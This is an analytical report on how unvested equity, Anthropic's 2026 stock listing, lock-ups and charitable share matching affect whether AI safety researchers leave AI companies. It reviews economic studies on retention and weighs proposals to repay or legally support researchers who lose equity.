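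On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that he planned to work for a nonprofit. The English report suggests AI safety research, but the fuller French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), suggests research on forecasting. The French version fits his remarks better, since he said that he would ideally do safety research but thought there was not enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

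He was also less sure of his decision than he had sounded in September. "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," he said at Stanford. He thought he might have had more influence by staying at Anthropic and doing safety research there, and he did not rule out going back.

No employer or funder had come forward publicly by 19 November, and there is no sign that anyone has compensated Coxon for the Anthropic shares or offered to. He may have private support, or be living on savings from three years of AI company pay.

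## Anthropic's stock-market listing and the freedom to sell shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Coxon announced his resignation. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third day at $87.64.

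Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who before the listing could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. Existing holders of all kinds sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, and the company sold the rest. Most employees will have to sell their shares on the public market, in stages.

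### How being able to sell changes the decision

Researchers who leave can live on the money from selling their vested shares, but a rising share price also increases the value of the unvested equity they lose. Anthropic's share prices show how large both effects can be.

Suppose a researcher is halfway through a four-year grant of 48,000 shares, with 24,000 vested, and needs $150,000 a year to live on. The table shows the pre-tax value of these shares at the price of Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer and at the November offer price.

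| | At $25.91 a share | At $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares, if sold | $622,000 | $1.99 million |
| Living costs covered | about 4 years | about 13 years |
| Unvested equity lost by leaving | $622,000 | $1.99 million |

At the April price, the researcher could already afford to leave for several years. The rise to $83 adds nine more years of security, which they may not need, and makes leaving cost almost $1.4 million more. For people who want money mainly for themselves, the extra loss probably matters less as they get richer. It matters more to people who plan to give their money away, as many Anthropic employees do, because a charity can usually make good use of the second $2 million too.

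The amount at stake also changes quickly. The researcher's unvested shares would have lost about $573,000 between the opening price on 19 November and the close on the third day. That is more than the top salary in Anthropic's March advertisement for alignment researchers.

### What staff can sell, and when

In practice, the researcher could not have raised $1.99 million in November. If the lock-up percentages apply to vested shares, the 10% that staff could sell on the first day would have brought in about $199,000 at the offer price, enough for 16 months. The 35% they can sell after the annual results, early in 2027, would bring in another $697,000.

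Most holders cannot sell the rest of their shares until Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027 or until 180 days after the prospectus (17 May), whichever comes first. Up to 3 billion shares could become available then, the largest single release in the schedule that Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took from the preliminary prospectus. The seven co-founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The restrictions also cover gifts, so many employees cannot donate most of their shares before spring, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

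Even after the lock-up, most employees will not be able to sell whenever they like. Once the first two chances to sell have passed, they will need a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to sell a set number of shares at a set price and date. Companies usually require these plans only of senior executives. Mint reports that Anthropic's staff can set one up only during a five-day window around quarterly results. They must then wait at least 30 days, and in many cases 60, before selling. An employee who sets up a plan around the first-quarter results might not receive any cash from it until the summer.

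The rule is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff without worrying that someone will trade on it. As a side effect, a researcher who sees something alarming inside the company cannot quickly sell shares to pay for leaving. It is unclear whether the plan requirement still applies after someone resigns.

Unlike vesting, the lock-up applies to former employees as well as current ones, so someone who resigns in December keeps their vested shares and can sell them on broadly the same schedule as their former colleagues. They lack cash for a few months. A modest bridging grant, or even a loan, would cover that gap, whereas replacing their unvested shares could cost millions.

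The staged releases may also help show why people have stayed at Anthropic. If they stayed mainly because they lacked savings, more should leave after the spring release, but if they stayed mainly for unvested equity, the release should make little difference. Changes in the share price or another safety incident could easily make the result hard to interpret.

### What the prospectus shows about keeping staff

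The listing met one of the two conditions for employees to receive shares from Anthropic's restricted stock units. Those who had also completed the required service could now receive their shares, while others had to keep working. According to NDTV Profit, at the end of June 2026 the company had yet to record $23.7 billion in expenses for these units and expected to do so over an average of about 2.1 years. That period roughly indicates how long the existing awards will give employees a financial reason to stay.

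The accounting figure understates what staff would now lose, because companies generally record such awards at their value on the day they grant them. At $83 a share, the units outstanding at the end of September were worth about $85 billion.

New grants can extend the incentive to stay. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, was less than two years into his original four-year grant when Anthropic gave him more options and 1.86 million stock units in February 2026. The units were worth about $155 million at the offer price, and Financial Express reports that they depend on his continued employment. If researchers also receive new grants before the old ones finish vesting, they will lose unvested equity whenever they leave.

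Rao's contract also gives him a year's salary, health coverage and some additional vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause or he leaves for "good reason". In executive contracts, "good reason" usually means something like a pay cut or a demotion, so a disagreement about safety probably would not qualify. Still, the clause shows that a company can let someone keep part of their unvested equity when they resign, though there is no sign that Anthropic offers this to its researchers.

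### Earlier chances to sell, and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic's staff had some opportunities to sell shares before the listing. In a 2025 buyback, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who left after 18 months would have kept their vested shares but could not have sold any in the buyback.

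Selling early also proved expensive. The buyback used the price from the March 2025 funding round. If that was about $5.61 a share, the figure Protos gives for that month, an employee who sold the full $2 million gave up shares that would have been worth almost $30 million at the offer price. This may make remaining staff reluctant to sell now, even if they want the freedom to leave. But past growth is a poor reason to expect more, and an employee with nearly all their wealth in one company is taking a large risk.

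The April 2026 tender offer was much bigger, at $4.66 billion, but IBTimes UK describes it as open to "selected shareholders", a group that included current and former employees. Anthropic's programmes were still smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*, which summarises a report by The Information. Anthropic's 2025 buyback set the same limit for current and former staff, whereas OpenAI, before it changed its rules in 2024, had let current staff sell up to five times as much as former staff in at least two offers.

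OpenAI's employees will depend on tender offers for longer than they expected. In June 2026, the company filed paperwork for a listing and was tentatively planning to go public as early as the end of the year. According to WVIA, Sam Altman told Fortune on 12 September that the listing would wait until 2027, citing safety. Some sceptics suspected financial reasons for the delay, including the cost of computing power, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

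Because of the delay, an OpenAI researcher who agrees that development should slow down and wants to leave to work on that has to wait longer for a public market in which to sell the shares that would support them.

### How matched gifts can reward staying

Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of the workforce takes part. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes the 3:1 match as a programme for early hires, so the match has become less generous for new recruits.

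Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company would add about $53 billion, an average match of 2.3 to 1. If the estimates are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher matching rate.

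A match makes leaving more expensive for anyone who cares about the charities. Employees cannot donate shares they never receive, so a leaver who had meant to give away unvested shares loses both the gift and the match. Suppose the researcher with 24,000 unvested shares planned to donate half of them:

| Value lost by leaving, at $83 a share | No match | 1:1 match | 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the researcher personally | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
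| To charities | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Total | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |

Under the 3:1 match, a committed donor could reasonably decide that $4 million for charity does more good than their work outside Anthropic, and stay. The match can retain staff even if Anthropic never meant it to, probably most of all the safety-minded employees whom nonprofits most want to hire.

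It is unclear whether the match still applies to vested shares that an employee pledged but had not donated before resigning. If it doesn't, the lock-up gives donors another reason to stay until at least spring, when they can transfer most of their shares. Otherwise, they can leave without reducing those gifts.

Pledging shares to charity also seems to give employees influence inside the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee shares, Class E, that has votes on certain limited matters but no financial value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. It is unclear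 whether employees lose these votes when they leave, but if they do, a safety researcher might have one more reason to stay.

A pledge also reduces the savings a donor can live on. If the researcher gives away half of their vested shares, the rest would cover about six and a half years of living costs at the offer price, instead of 13. That is still plenty, but someone with a smaller grant might have pledged the money they would need to leave. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity while the donor suggests where it should go. The donor cannot take shares back for living costs once they are in the fund.

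Generous employees may be no less free to leave than others, since someone who has decided to give away most of their wealth may already be content to live on a nonprofit salary. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety employee, wrote in September that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. If he meant that, he is not staying at the company for his unvested shares.

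OpenAI did not let its staff donate shares until 2025, and there is no sign of a donation match like Anthropic's. Its employees therefore face less of this pressure to stay, but they had to wait longer to support any cause with their shares.

### Whether wealthy staff could pay for colleagues to leave

On paper, the money would be easy to find. If 100 researchers left and each lost $2 million in unvested equity, replacing it would cost $200 million, less than 1% of TechCrunch's estimate of what employees have pledged to charity. If the share price rose, the losses to be covered would rise too. A fund that held Anthropic shares could still cover them, since one donated share would replace one lost share at any price, but a nonprofit that held cash might fall short.

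Turning charitable pledges into payments to former colleagues would be harder. In the United States, tax rules effectively prevent donor-advised funds from making grants to individuals, so a donor could not use one to compensate a friend for lost equity. The fund could support a nonprofit that hired the friend, but a charity generally has to keep pay reasonable for the work, and a $2 million payment for lost shares might be hard to justify. Employees could instead make personal gifts from money they have not pledged, but those gifts would not be matched, and the lock-up limits how much most employees can give until spring.

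Wealthy staff are therefore more likely to fund salaries and research costs outside the company than to replace the equity that colleagues lose by leaving. That funding would help people who lack savings or a job to go to. It would do less for a colleague who has $2 million in vested shares and can already afford to leave, but is staying for another $2 million that has not yet vested.

A nonprofit that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares may also be less independent, because it has a financial interest in the company's success even if all its staff have left Anthropic. Selling the shares promptly would reduce that interest, although the nonprofit might still hope for more gifts from the same donors. There is no public sign that Anthropic employees have set up a fund to compensate colleagues who leave.

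### Money pledged and money received

TechCrunch estimated future giving tied to Anthropic at about $156 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. This total combines employee pledges, the company's match and the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 5% of its shares. Within days, Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 a share and got about $144 billion. Neither total includes the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity. With that promise included, roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

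Other estimates are annual and cover more than one company. Nan Ransohoff, who leads public goods work at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, expected roughly $40 billion a year, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. About a week later, OpenAI postponed its listing, so part of the money will probably come later than he assumed.

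Some people doubt that so much will reach charities soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, said that spending philanthropic money well is hard. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so donated shares can stay in them for years.

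By 23 November 2026, the main promises stood as follows:

| Source | Estimated value | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Holds the shares, but has no timetable for giving |
| Employee pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Lock-up blocks most gifts until spring 2027 |
| Company match | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable, with recipients undecided |

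Safety research outside the companies will get only part of this money, perhaps a small part. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. But that movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and charities in those fields are already preparing for the money. The Public Benefit Fund looks less promising for independent researchers, because Anthropic has said that much of its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is meant to enable other kinds of giving.

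Most of the company's announced cash commitments also go to causes other than safety work. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The commitment closest to safety work, $40 million for Public First Action, pays for political campaigning for AI safeguards, not research. No gift to an independent safety organisation has yet been publicly traced to the listing, so a researcher who leaves Anthropic this winter will have to rely on savings, a new employer or funders who had money before the shares began trading.

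## What economic research shows about vesting, pay and quitting

Kokotajlo and Coxon both left, so their cases are little help in judging how many researchers stay because of unvested equity. Economists have studied whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs in much larger groups, mostly ordinary staff and executives at companies outside AI. They have also studied how much pay scientists will give up for work they prefer, and how AI researchers move between universities and companies.

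### Stock options for ordinary staff

An ordinary employee can do little to change a company's share price, so options are a weak way to get that person to act in shareholders' interests. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020), companies may also grant options to keep staff, which saves the cost of recruiting and training replacements.

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, tested whether stock options keep staff. They used data from many workplaces to track turnover at companies that had granted options to a broad range of employees. In the three years after a large grant, while the options were typically still vesting, annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points. They give the example of a company that normally loses 20% of its staff a year and grants options to half its employees. If the whole effect comes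 from the employees with options, their annual turnover falls from 20% to 16%.

That fall could be a coincidence, for instance if companies tend to grant options when their staff are already content. The economists therefore looked at how the stock market performed after each grant. Options are worth little if share prices have fallen since the grant, so they should discourage people from quitting only when the market has done well. Turnover fell only in those cases. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the options made the difference, because a strong market also tends to bring more offers from other employers, which should make people more likely to leave.

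A 2014 draft of *The Option To Quit* found a larger effect at market leaders, meaning companies with unusually high valuations, market shares or profit margins for their industry. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably qualify based on their valuations. But the data cover workplaces, not individuals, so they can't show how much any particular person gave up by leaving.

### Executives whose options vested early

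Studying executives is harder, because a board may give the most unvested equity to the people it is most afraid of losing. That could hide the equity's effect on retention, and several earlier studies had found no link between unvested equity and executive departures. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) used a change in American accounting rules to avoid this problem.

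The new rule, which regulators adopted in December 2004, made companies record stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had granted years earlier. But a company could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. The study covers 723 companies that did so. On average, their chief executives' options vested 19 months early, and a departing chief executive could keep an extra $0.8 million, about as much as a year's equity pay.

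Comparing these companies with others would still mislead, since a company might speed up vesting as a parting gift to someone who was already leaving. The economists therefore used the date each company's financial year ended. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those with year-ends between January and May had until 2006. Companies had chosen these dates long before, for reasons unrelated to whether their executives wanted to leave in 2005.

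Departures followed the deadlines, rising first at the companies with the 2005 deadline and a year later at the others. In the main estimate, a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in the share of options that vested early raised chief executives' yearly rate of voluntary departure from 5% to 21.2%. For a broader group of top executives, the rate rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues also looked at outside directors, who held little unvested equity, and found no rise in their departures. This makes it less likely that something else about those companies drove people away. However, their estimates in the draft were different. They put the extra equity at $1.5 million and the rise in chief executives' departures at 6% to 19%. The direction of the result looks solid, but its size is less certain. The result also applies only to companies that the deadline pushed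 into acting, which may not be typical.

The companies responded to the departures by raising pay. Where executives had left, those who remained got 11% more on average, and newly hired chief executives got 32% more, compared with companies that had also sped up vesting but lost nobody. AI companies might react similarly if outside money helped many safety researchers leave. Larger grants to the remaining staff would then make each later departure more expensive for funders to cover.

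### Delaying a departure and preventing one

Unvested equity might delay someone's departure or prevent it. For ordinary staff, the evidence points mostly to delay. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that turnover rose in the fourth year after a grant, when the options had probably all vested, reversing 87% of the earlier fall in turnover. They think the true reversal is larger, because some companies had made a second grant by then, giving staff a new reason to stay. The abstract of the published version describes the rise as equal to the whole earlier fall.

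Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, studied individual employees whose options vested on partly random dates, and compared quitting just after those dates with the usual pattern. Option holders' quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. The rise appeared only in voluntary departures and was larger for people with more valuable options. The economists calculate that the options delayed these departures by three to five months.

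Such large percentage increases can still mean few people. If 1% of option holders quit in an ordinary month, the monthly rate just after vesting would be about 2% to 3.4%. The method also misses anyone who stays for good because of their options, since it picks up only people who eventually quit.

It is less clear what happened with the executives. Angela Ahrendts, the head of the fashion company Burberry, clearly delayed leaving. She announced in 2013 that she was going to Apple, then stayed for most of a year, until an £8 million grant vested. But the main estimate in the accounting study covers only departures in the year after the options vested early. Some of those executives might have left anyway 19 months later, when the options would have vested on the old schedule. The 2015 draft reports that departures at the first group of companies fell again a year later, as one would expect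 if many people waiting to go had left at once.

Repeated grants can nearly prevent departures rather than just delay them. The ordinary employees reached a point when a grant had finished vesting and they would lose little money by leaving, but someone who keeps getting new grants never reaches it. Monthly vesting also removes the single date that people might wait for, so a researcher who means to leave "after the next vesting date" could repeat the plan every month for years.

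### How much pay scientists give up for work they prefer

A researcher who moves to a nonprofit usually takes a pay cut and loses unvested equity. Economists call extra pay for an unattractive job a compensating differential. By the same logic, employers can pay less for an attractive job and still fill it. This effect is hard to detect in ordinary pay data because able people tend to get jobs that are both better paid and more pleasant.

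An invented example with two scientists shows the problem:

| | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that forbids publishing | Job taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $200,000 | $230,000 | Allows publishing |
| Weaker scientist | $120,000 | $150,000 | Forbids publishing |

Each scientist's offer from a job that let them publish was $30,000 lower than their other offer. Someone who saw only the jobs they took would wrongly conclude that jobs that allow publishing pay $50,000 more.

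*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers made to biologists who had finished their doctorates and received several offers. Offers that gave the same person more scope to do open science, for example by publishing, came with lower pay. The result held when Stern left out offers from universities, so it was not just a difference between universities and companies. But it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

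The job offers Stern studied show what employers would pay, but not the most a scientist would give up to publish. The stronger scientist in the example gave up $30,000 but might have given up $80,000. The biologists in the study were also early in their careers and choosing between new jobs, so they did not have to give up a large grant from their current employer.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, partly disagree with him. They studied how more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering weighed the freedom to publish against higher pay. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates asked for more pay if they cared about recognition from other scientists or about contributing to society, and for less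 if they cared more about money. They were about to enter the job market, and some may have chosen differently once they had real offers.

The wide spread matters for nonprofits because they only need enough people at the committed end of the range to accept a pay cut, not the average researcher. But candidates who trained at top institutions or thought themselves very able put a higher price on publishing, and they also cost more to hire even when they could publish. If safety researchers are similar, the strongest ones may care most about the work and still expect the highest salaries.

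Stern's biologists had to choose between open science and higher pay, whereas safety researchers can often earn more doing similar work inside an AI company than outside one. They have a reason to take a pay cut only if they think outside work is better in some way, for example because they can criticise the companies freely.

### What the data on AI researchers show

The top 1% of publishing AI scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Akcigit, Chikis, Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) found this by linking publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The gap is much smaller for most researchers. According to *Attention and money is all you need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry earned 63%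 more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year.

Most of the growth in these moves comes from young researchers joining large companies that are at least 20 years old, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The study measures what researchers earned, not what they would lose by leaving, so it can't show whether unvested equity keeps them in industry.

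In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar shift in the careers of about 150,000 computer science researchers. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhD graduates working in academia three years later fell from about 61% to 47%. The share working at six big technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, rose from 5% to 11%. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

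They also tested how publishing a paper affects careers by comparing people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected despite similar reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. Among students, however, acceptance made women more likely to get permanent-track university posts but no more likely to move to the six companies, and the reverse was true for men. The study doesn't establish why, and employers may have treated the two groups differently. The result is still a reason not to assume that everyone in the field responds to an opportunity in the same way.

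The best recent figures on moves between AI companies come from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Nolan reports, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind, it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The figures are approximate because Zeki's public sources miss some people.

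Fast hiring raises the ratio even if staff leave at the same rate, which makes Anthropic look better. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Since 2022 the number of these staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the researchers and engineers it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21%. Anthropic therefore probably did keep a larger share of its staff, but the figures don't show how much of this was due to unvested equity, a coming listing or belief in the company.

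DeepMind's decline may partly reflect the trade-off that Stern measured. According to Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, the company's hiring and departure figures worsened while it was tightening its publishing rules, which included a six-month embargo on some papers. Researchers who valued the freedom to publish lost part of what made the job attractive, even if their pay stayed the same. But rivals were also making large offers, so it's hard to say how much the rules mattered.

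Nolan gives no figure for DeepMind staff who moved to nonprofits. They would be among the 40% of recent leavers who did not go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, along with people who joined startups or universities.

No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI safety researchers how pay or unvested equity affects where they choose to work. Reporting on prominent moves is a weak substitute. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists money, computing power, a company's chance of leading the field and trust in its leaders as the main considerations for top researchers. Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his startup's team. His case shows that a large payment doesn't guarantee that someone will stay, but he moved to another company that could offer him shares.

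A useful survey would include people who have stayed at AI companies and ask respondents to choose between specific jobs with different salaries and different amounts of lost equity. It would have to be anonymous, and respondents might still overstate how much they would sacrifice, because their choices would be hypothetical.

### How far the results carry over to safety researchers

The executives are the closest match to AI researchers in the amount of money at stake. Their extra $0.8 million was about a year's equity pay, while a researcher halfway through a four-year grant has two years' worth unvested, or much more if the share price has risen. This suggests a strong effect, but an executive who leaves can often find another highly paid job, while a researcher who joins a nonprofit earns less every year. Replacing the lost equity would therefore probably lead fewer researchers to leave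 than the jump from 5% to 21% suggests.

The studies also give some idea of how many payments would go to people who were leaving anyway. If a fund replaced all unvested equity and researchers responded like the ordinary staff in the example from *The Option to Quit*, 20 out of 100 would leave each year instead of 16, so the fund would pay 20 people to gain four extra departures. If they responded like the chief executives, about 21 would leave instead of five, and roughly three-quarters of the payments would go to people who would otherwise have stayed, at least for that year. The figure for safety researchers could fall between these or outside them. A fund could waste fewer payments by paying only people who were moving into safety work, since many ordinary leavers go to rivals.

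The average effects of pay and vesting on quitting are less informative when people have strong moral motives. Money would not change the decision of someone as determined as Kokotajlo, or of someone who thinks they do more good inside a company. No study has estimated how many researchers fall between these positions.

A delay in leaving matters much more to someone with short timelines, who believes AI will transform or endanger the world within a few years. Five months is about 1% of a 30-year career, but 14% of the time left for someone who thinks safety research can make a difference for only three more years. Waiting three years for a grant to vest would use up all of that time. An effect on turnover that economists call "temporary" would then, by that person's estimate, keep them out of safety research for as long as it could help.

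The same belief can make unvested equity less attractive, because money due in 2029 is worth little to someone who doubts that people will survive until then. This may help explain why Coxon didn't wait two more months for his first shares. But a researcher who expects AI to go well and make its owners extremely rich has more reason to stay.

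## Proposals to repay researchers who gave up equity

If the prospect of losing shares keeps some researchers at AI companies, a funder could offer to cover part of the loss. People suggested this publicly in spring 2024, when Kokotajlo seemed to have lost most of his family's wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. Their suggestions mainly concerned vested equity and the freedom to criticise a company. Covering the unvested equity that leavers normally lose would be a larger task and raise different problems.

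### Repayment, matching and a prize

On LessWrong, simeon_c guessed that repaying Kokotajlo in full would be too much for funders, and suggested that they pay part of the loss or honour him in some other way. simeon_c thought this would reward a public service and encourage later safety researchers to refuse similar agreements. Another user added that the idea could be worthwhile even if Kokotajlo's sacrifice was not, because the next person might be less willing to bear the cost alone.

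A more detailed proposal followed on 29 May 2024. Donors would cover half of whatever a whistleblower lost, so speaking out would still be expensive but would do less damage to a family's plans for a house, schooling or retirement. The proposal's author thought this was good value, guessing that safety foundations would pay $1 million to $10 million to place one person of integrity inside OpenAI.

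The same proposal included a yearly prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone who had made personal sacrifices to keep their integrity in AI. Judges with a record of integrity would vote on the winner. Investigators would check the candidate first, aiming for at least 90% confidence that the judges would still endorse the award ten years later.

OpenAI had promised six days earlier not to cancel anyone's vested units, so Kokotajlo probably no longer faced a loss by the time anyone proposed matching half of it. No record can be found of a payment to him from any of these proposals, or of a working matching fund or prize of this kind.

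In *OpenAI Exodus*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI itself should return Kokotajlo's vested equity and promise all former staff in writing that they could sell in future tender offers. OpenAI's later promises came close to this, at no cost to donors.

*Pay to get AI safety info from behind NDA wall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested paying people to break confidentiality agreements they had already signed. The money would cover their legal defence, any penalties and the damage to their careers. This is much riskier than supporting someone like Kokotajlo, who refused a new agreement but kept the company's secrets, because the company could sue the funder as well as the employee.

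### Paying for lawyers instead

One commenter on simeon_c's proposal preferred to fund legal action against OpenAI. The commenter doubted that the threat to vested equity would survive in court, and thought a ruling against it would reassure former staff more than the possibility of strangers raising some money for them. Many former staff might never hear about the fundraising. Repayment would also make donors bear the cost of OpenAI's bad behaviour while the company kept the equity.

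Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that legal defence was a slightly better use of money, though he guessed that both were worth funding. When a user offered to donate to either, Habryka said he would try to post an opportunity if he found a clear one, but none appears in the discussion.

Getting legal advice before leaving might have been cheaper still. A commenter on *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* thought staff who had not yet signed could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak if they consulted a lawyer first. A contract generally binds people only if each side gives something, and OpenAI was offering departing staff units they had already earned. But the commenter noted that OpenAI could get around this by adding a small concession, such as a promise not to disparage the employee in return.

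AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* estimates legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. Even at the top of that range, the $2 million needed to replace one person's equity would pay for ten cases, and one favourable ruling could help everyone with the same contract. Legal funding therefore looks like the better response to a threat against vested equity. It would not help researchers who lose unvested equity simply by leaving, such as Coxon, who had no obvious legal claim to it.

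### The terms of a repayment scheme

A funder could promise money in advance or reward people afterwards. In the discussion of paying for confidential information, one commenter preferred rewards afterwards, because people who expected money might delay speaking until they had it. Someone replied that most people would be too frightened to rely on help that might never come. Paying first is also difficult for the funder, which cannot judge how useful the information is until someone reveals it. The suggested solution was for trusted experts to hear an outline of the information and advise whether to pay, though even this might breach the confidentiality agreement.

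A scheme that pays people for refusing an exit agreement needs none of this secrecy. The funder can read the agreement, confirm that the person did not sign it, and calculate the loss. It could publish its rules in advance and pay only after the company had cancelled the equity. If the company later backed down, as OpenAI did, the recipient could return the money.

The rules would also determine who qualifies. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired, would qualify under a scheme for people who refuse exit terms but not under one for people who resign over safety. The reverse is true of Coxon. Any scheme would also need a rule for people who return to an AI company. William Saunders, who left OpenAI and signed the 2024 open letter, now works at Anthropic, according to AIWI. If a fund had replaced his lost equity so that he could work independently, it would have to decide whether he could keep the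 money.

Shares that nobody can sell freely are hard to value. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months and holds about $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. If a company cancelled equity like his, repaying half at the official price would cost $350,000, perhaps more than half of what the owner thought it was worth. A fund could instead promise half of whatever the shares eventually sell for. Nobody would then have to agree on a price in advance, but the researcher might wait years for the money and the fund could not predict its costs.

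Who makes these decisions matters most when the rules are vague. A panel that asks whether a resignation was brave or useful will probably favour people who share its views. Checking whether a person refused a contract requires much less judgement.

### What it would cost

The table compares the cost of supporting 20 people who each lose $2 million in shares, then repeats the comparison with the shares worth five times as much. The 2024 proposals did not include the cap, which is added here as an illustration.

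| | $2 million lost per person | Shares worth five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | $40 million | $200 million |
| 50% match | $20 million | $100 million |
| 50% match, at most $500,000 each | $10 million | $10 million |
| Legal costs of $200,000 each | $4 million | $4 million |

A fivefold rise is plausible, given that Anthropic's share price rose nearly thirteenfold in 18 months. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan. Matching half the losses of 20 people would cost more than half of that grant at the lower share price and nearly three times the grant at the higher one.

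The cost per extra departure depends on how many recipients would have left anyway. The research on ordinary staff suggests that 20 payments of $1 million each might produce four extra departures, at a cost of $5 million per departure. The results for chief executives suggest about $1.3 million per departure. Both figures are probably too low, because they assume that replacing half the equity works as well as replacing all of it. Even $5 million would pay a research scientist at the top of FAR.AI's salary range for 26 years.

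Given these figures, a general offer to match unvested equity looks like poor value unless the researchers are exceptional or the money changes many decisions. An offer limited to people who refuse restrictive exit terms would cost much less, because few people would need it. If companies concluded from the offer that threats against vested equity no longer worked, the funder might never have to pay.

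### Objections to paying leavers

Repayment would make a leaver's sacrifice less convincing. If a fund had repaid Coxon in cash, he could still have told Axios that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but critics would have given him less credit for leaving. Under a 50% match, someone who lost $2 million would still be $1 million worse off, and the proposal's author thought that accepting that loss would be good evidence of integrity. If the reward were a surprise, the first few recipients would have left expecting to lose the money, but later leavers would expect to be repaid.

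Preserving the signal should not override every other concern, because a researcher who can explain a danger in public, with reasons others can check, is more useful than one who has lost a fortune and must keep silent.

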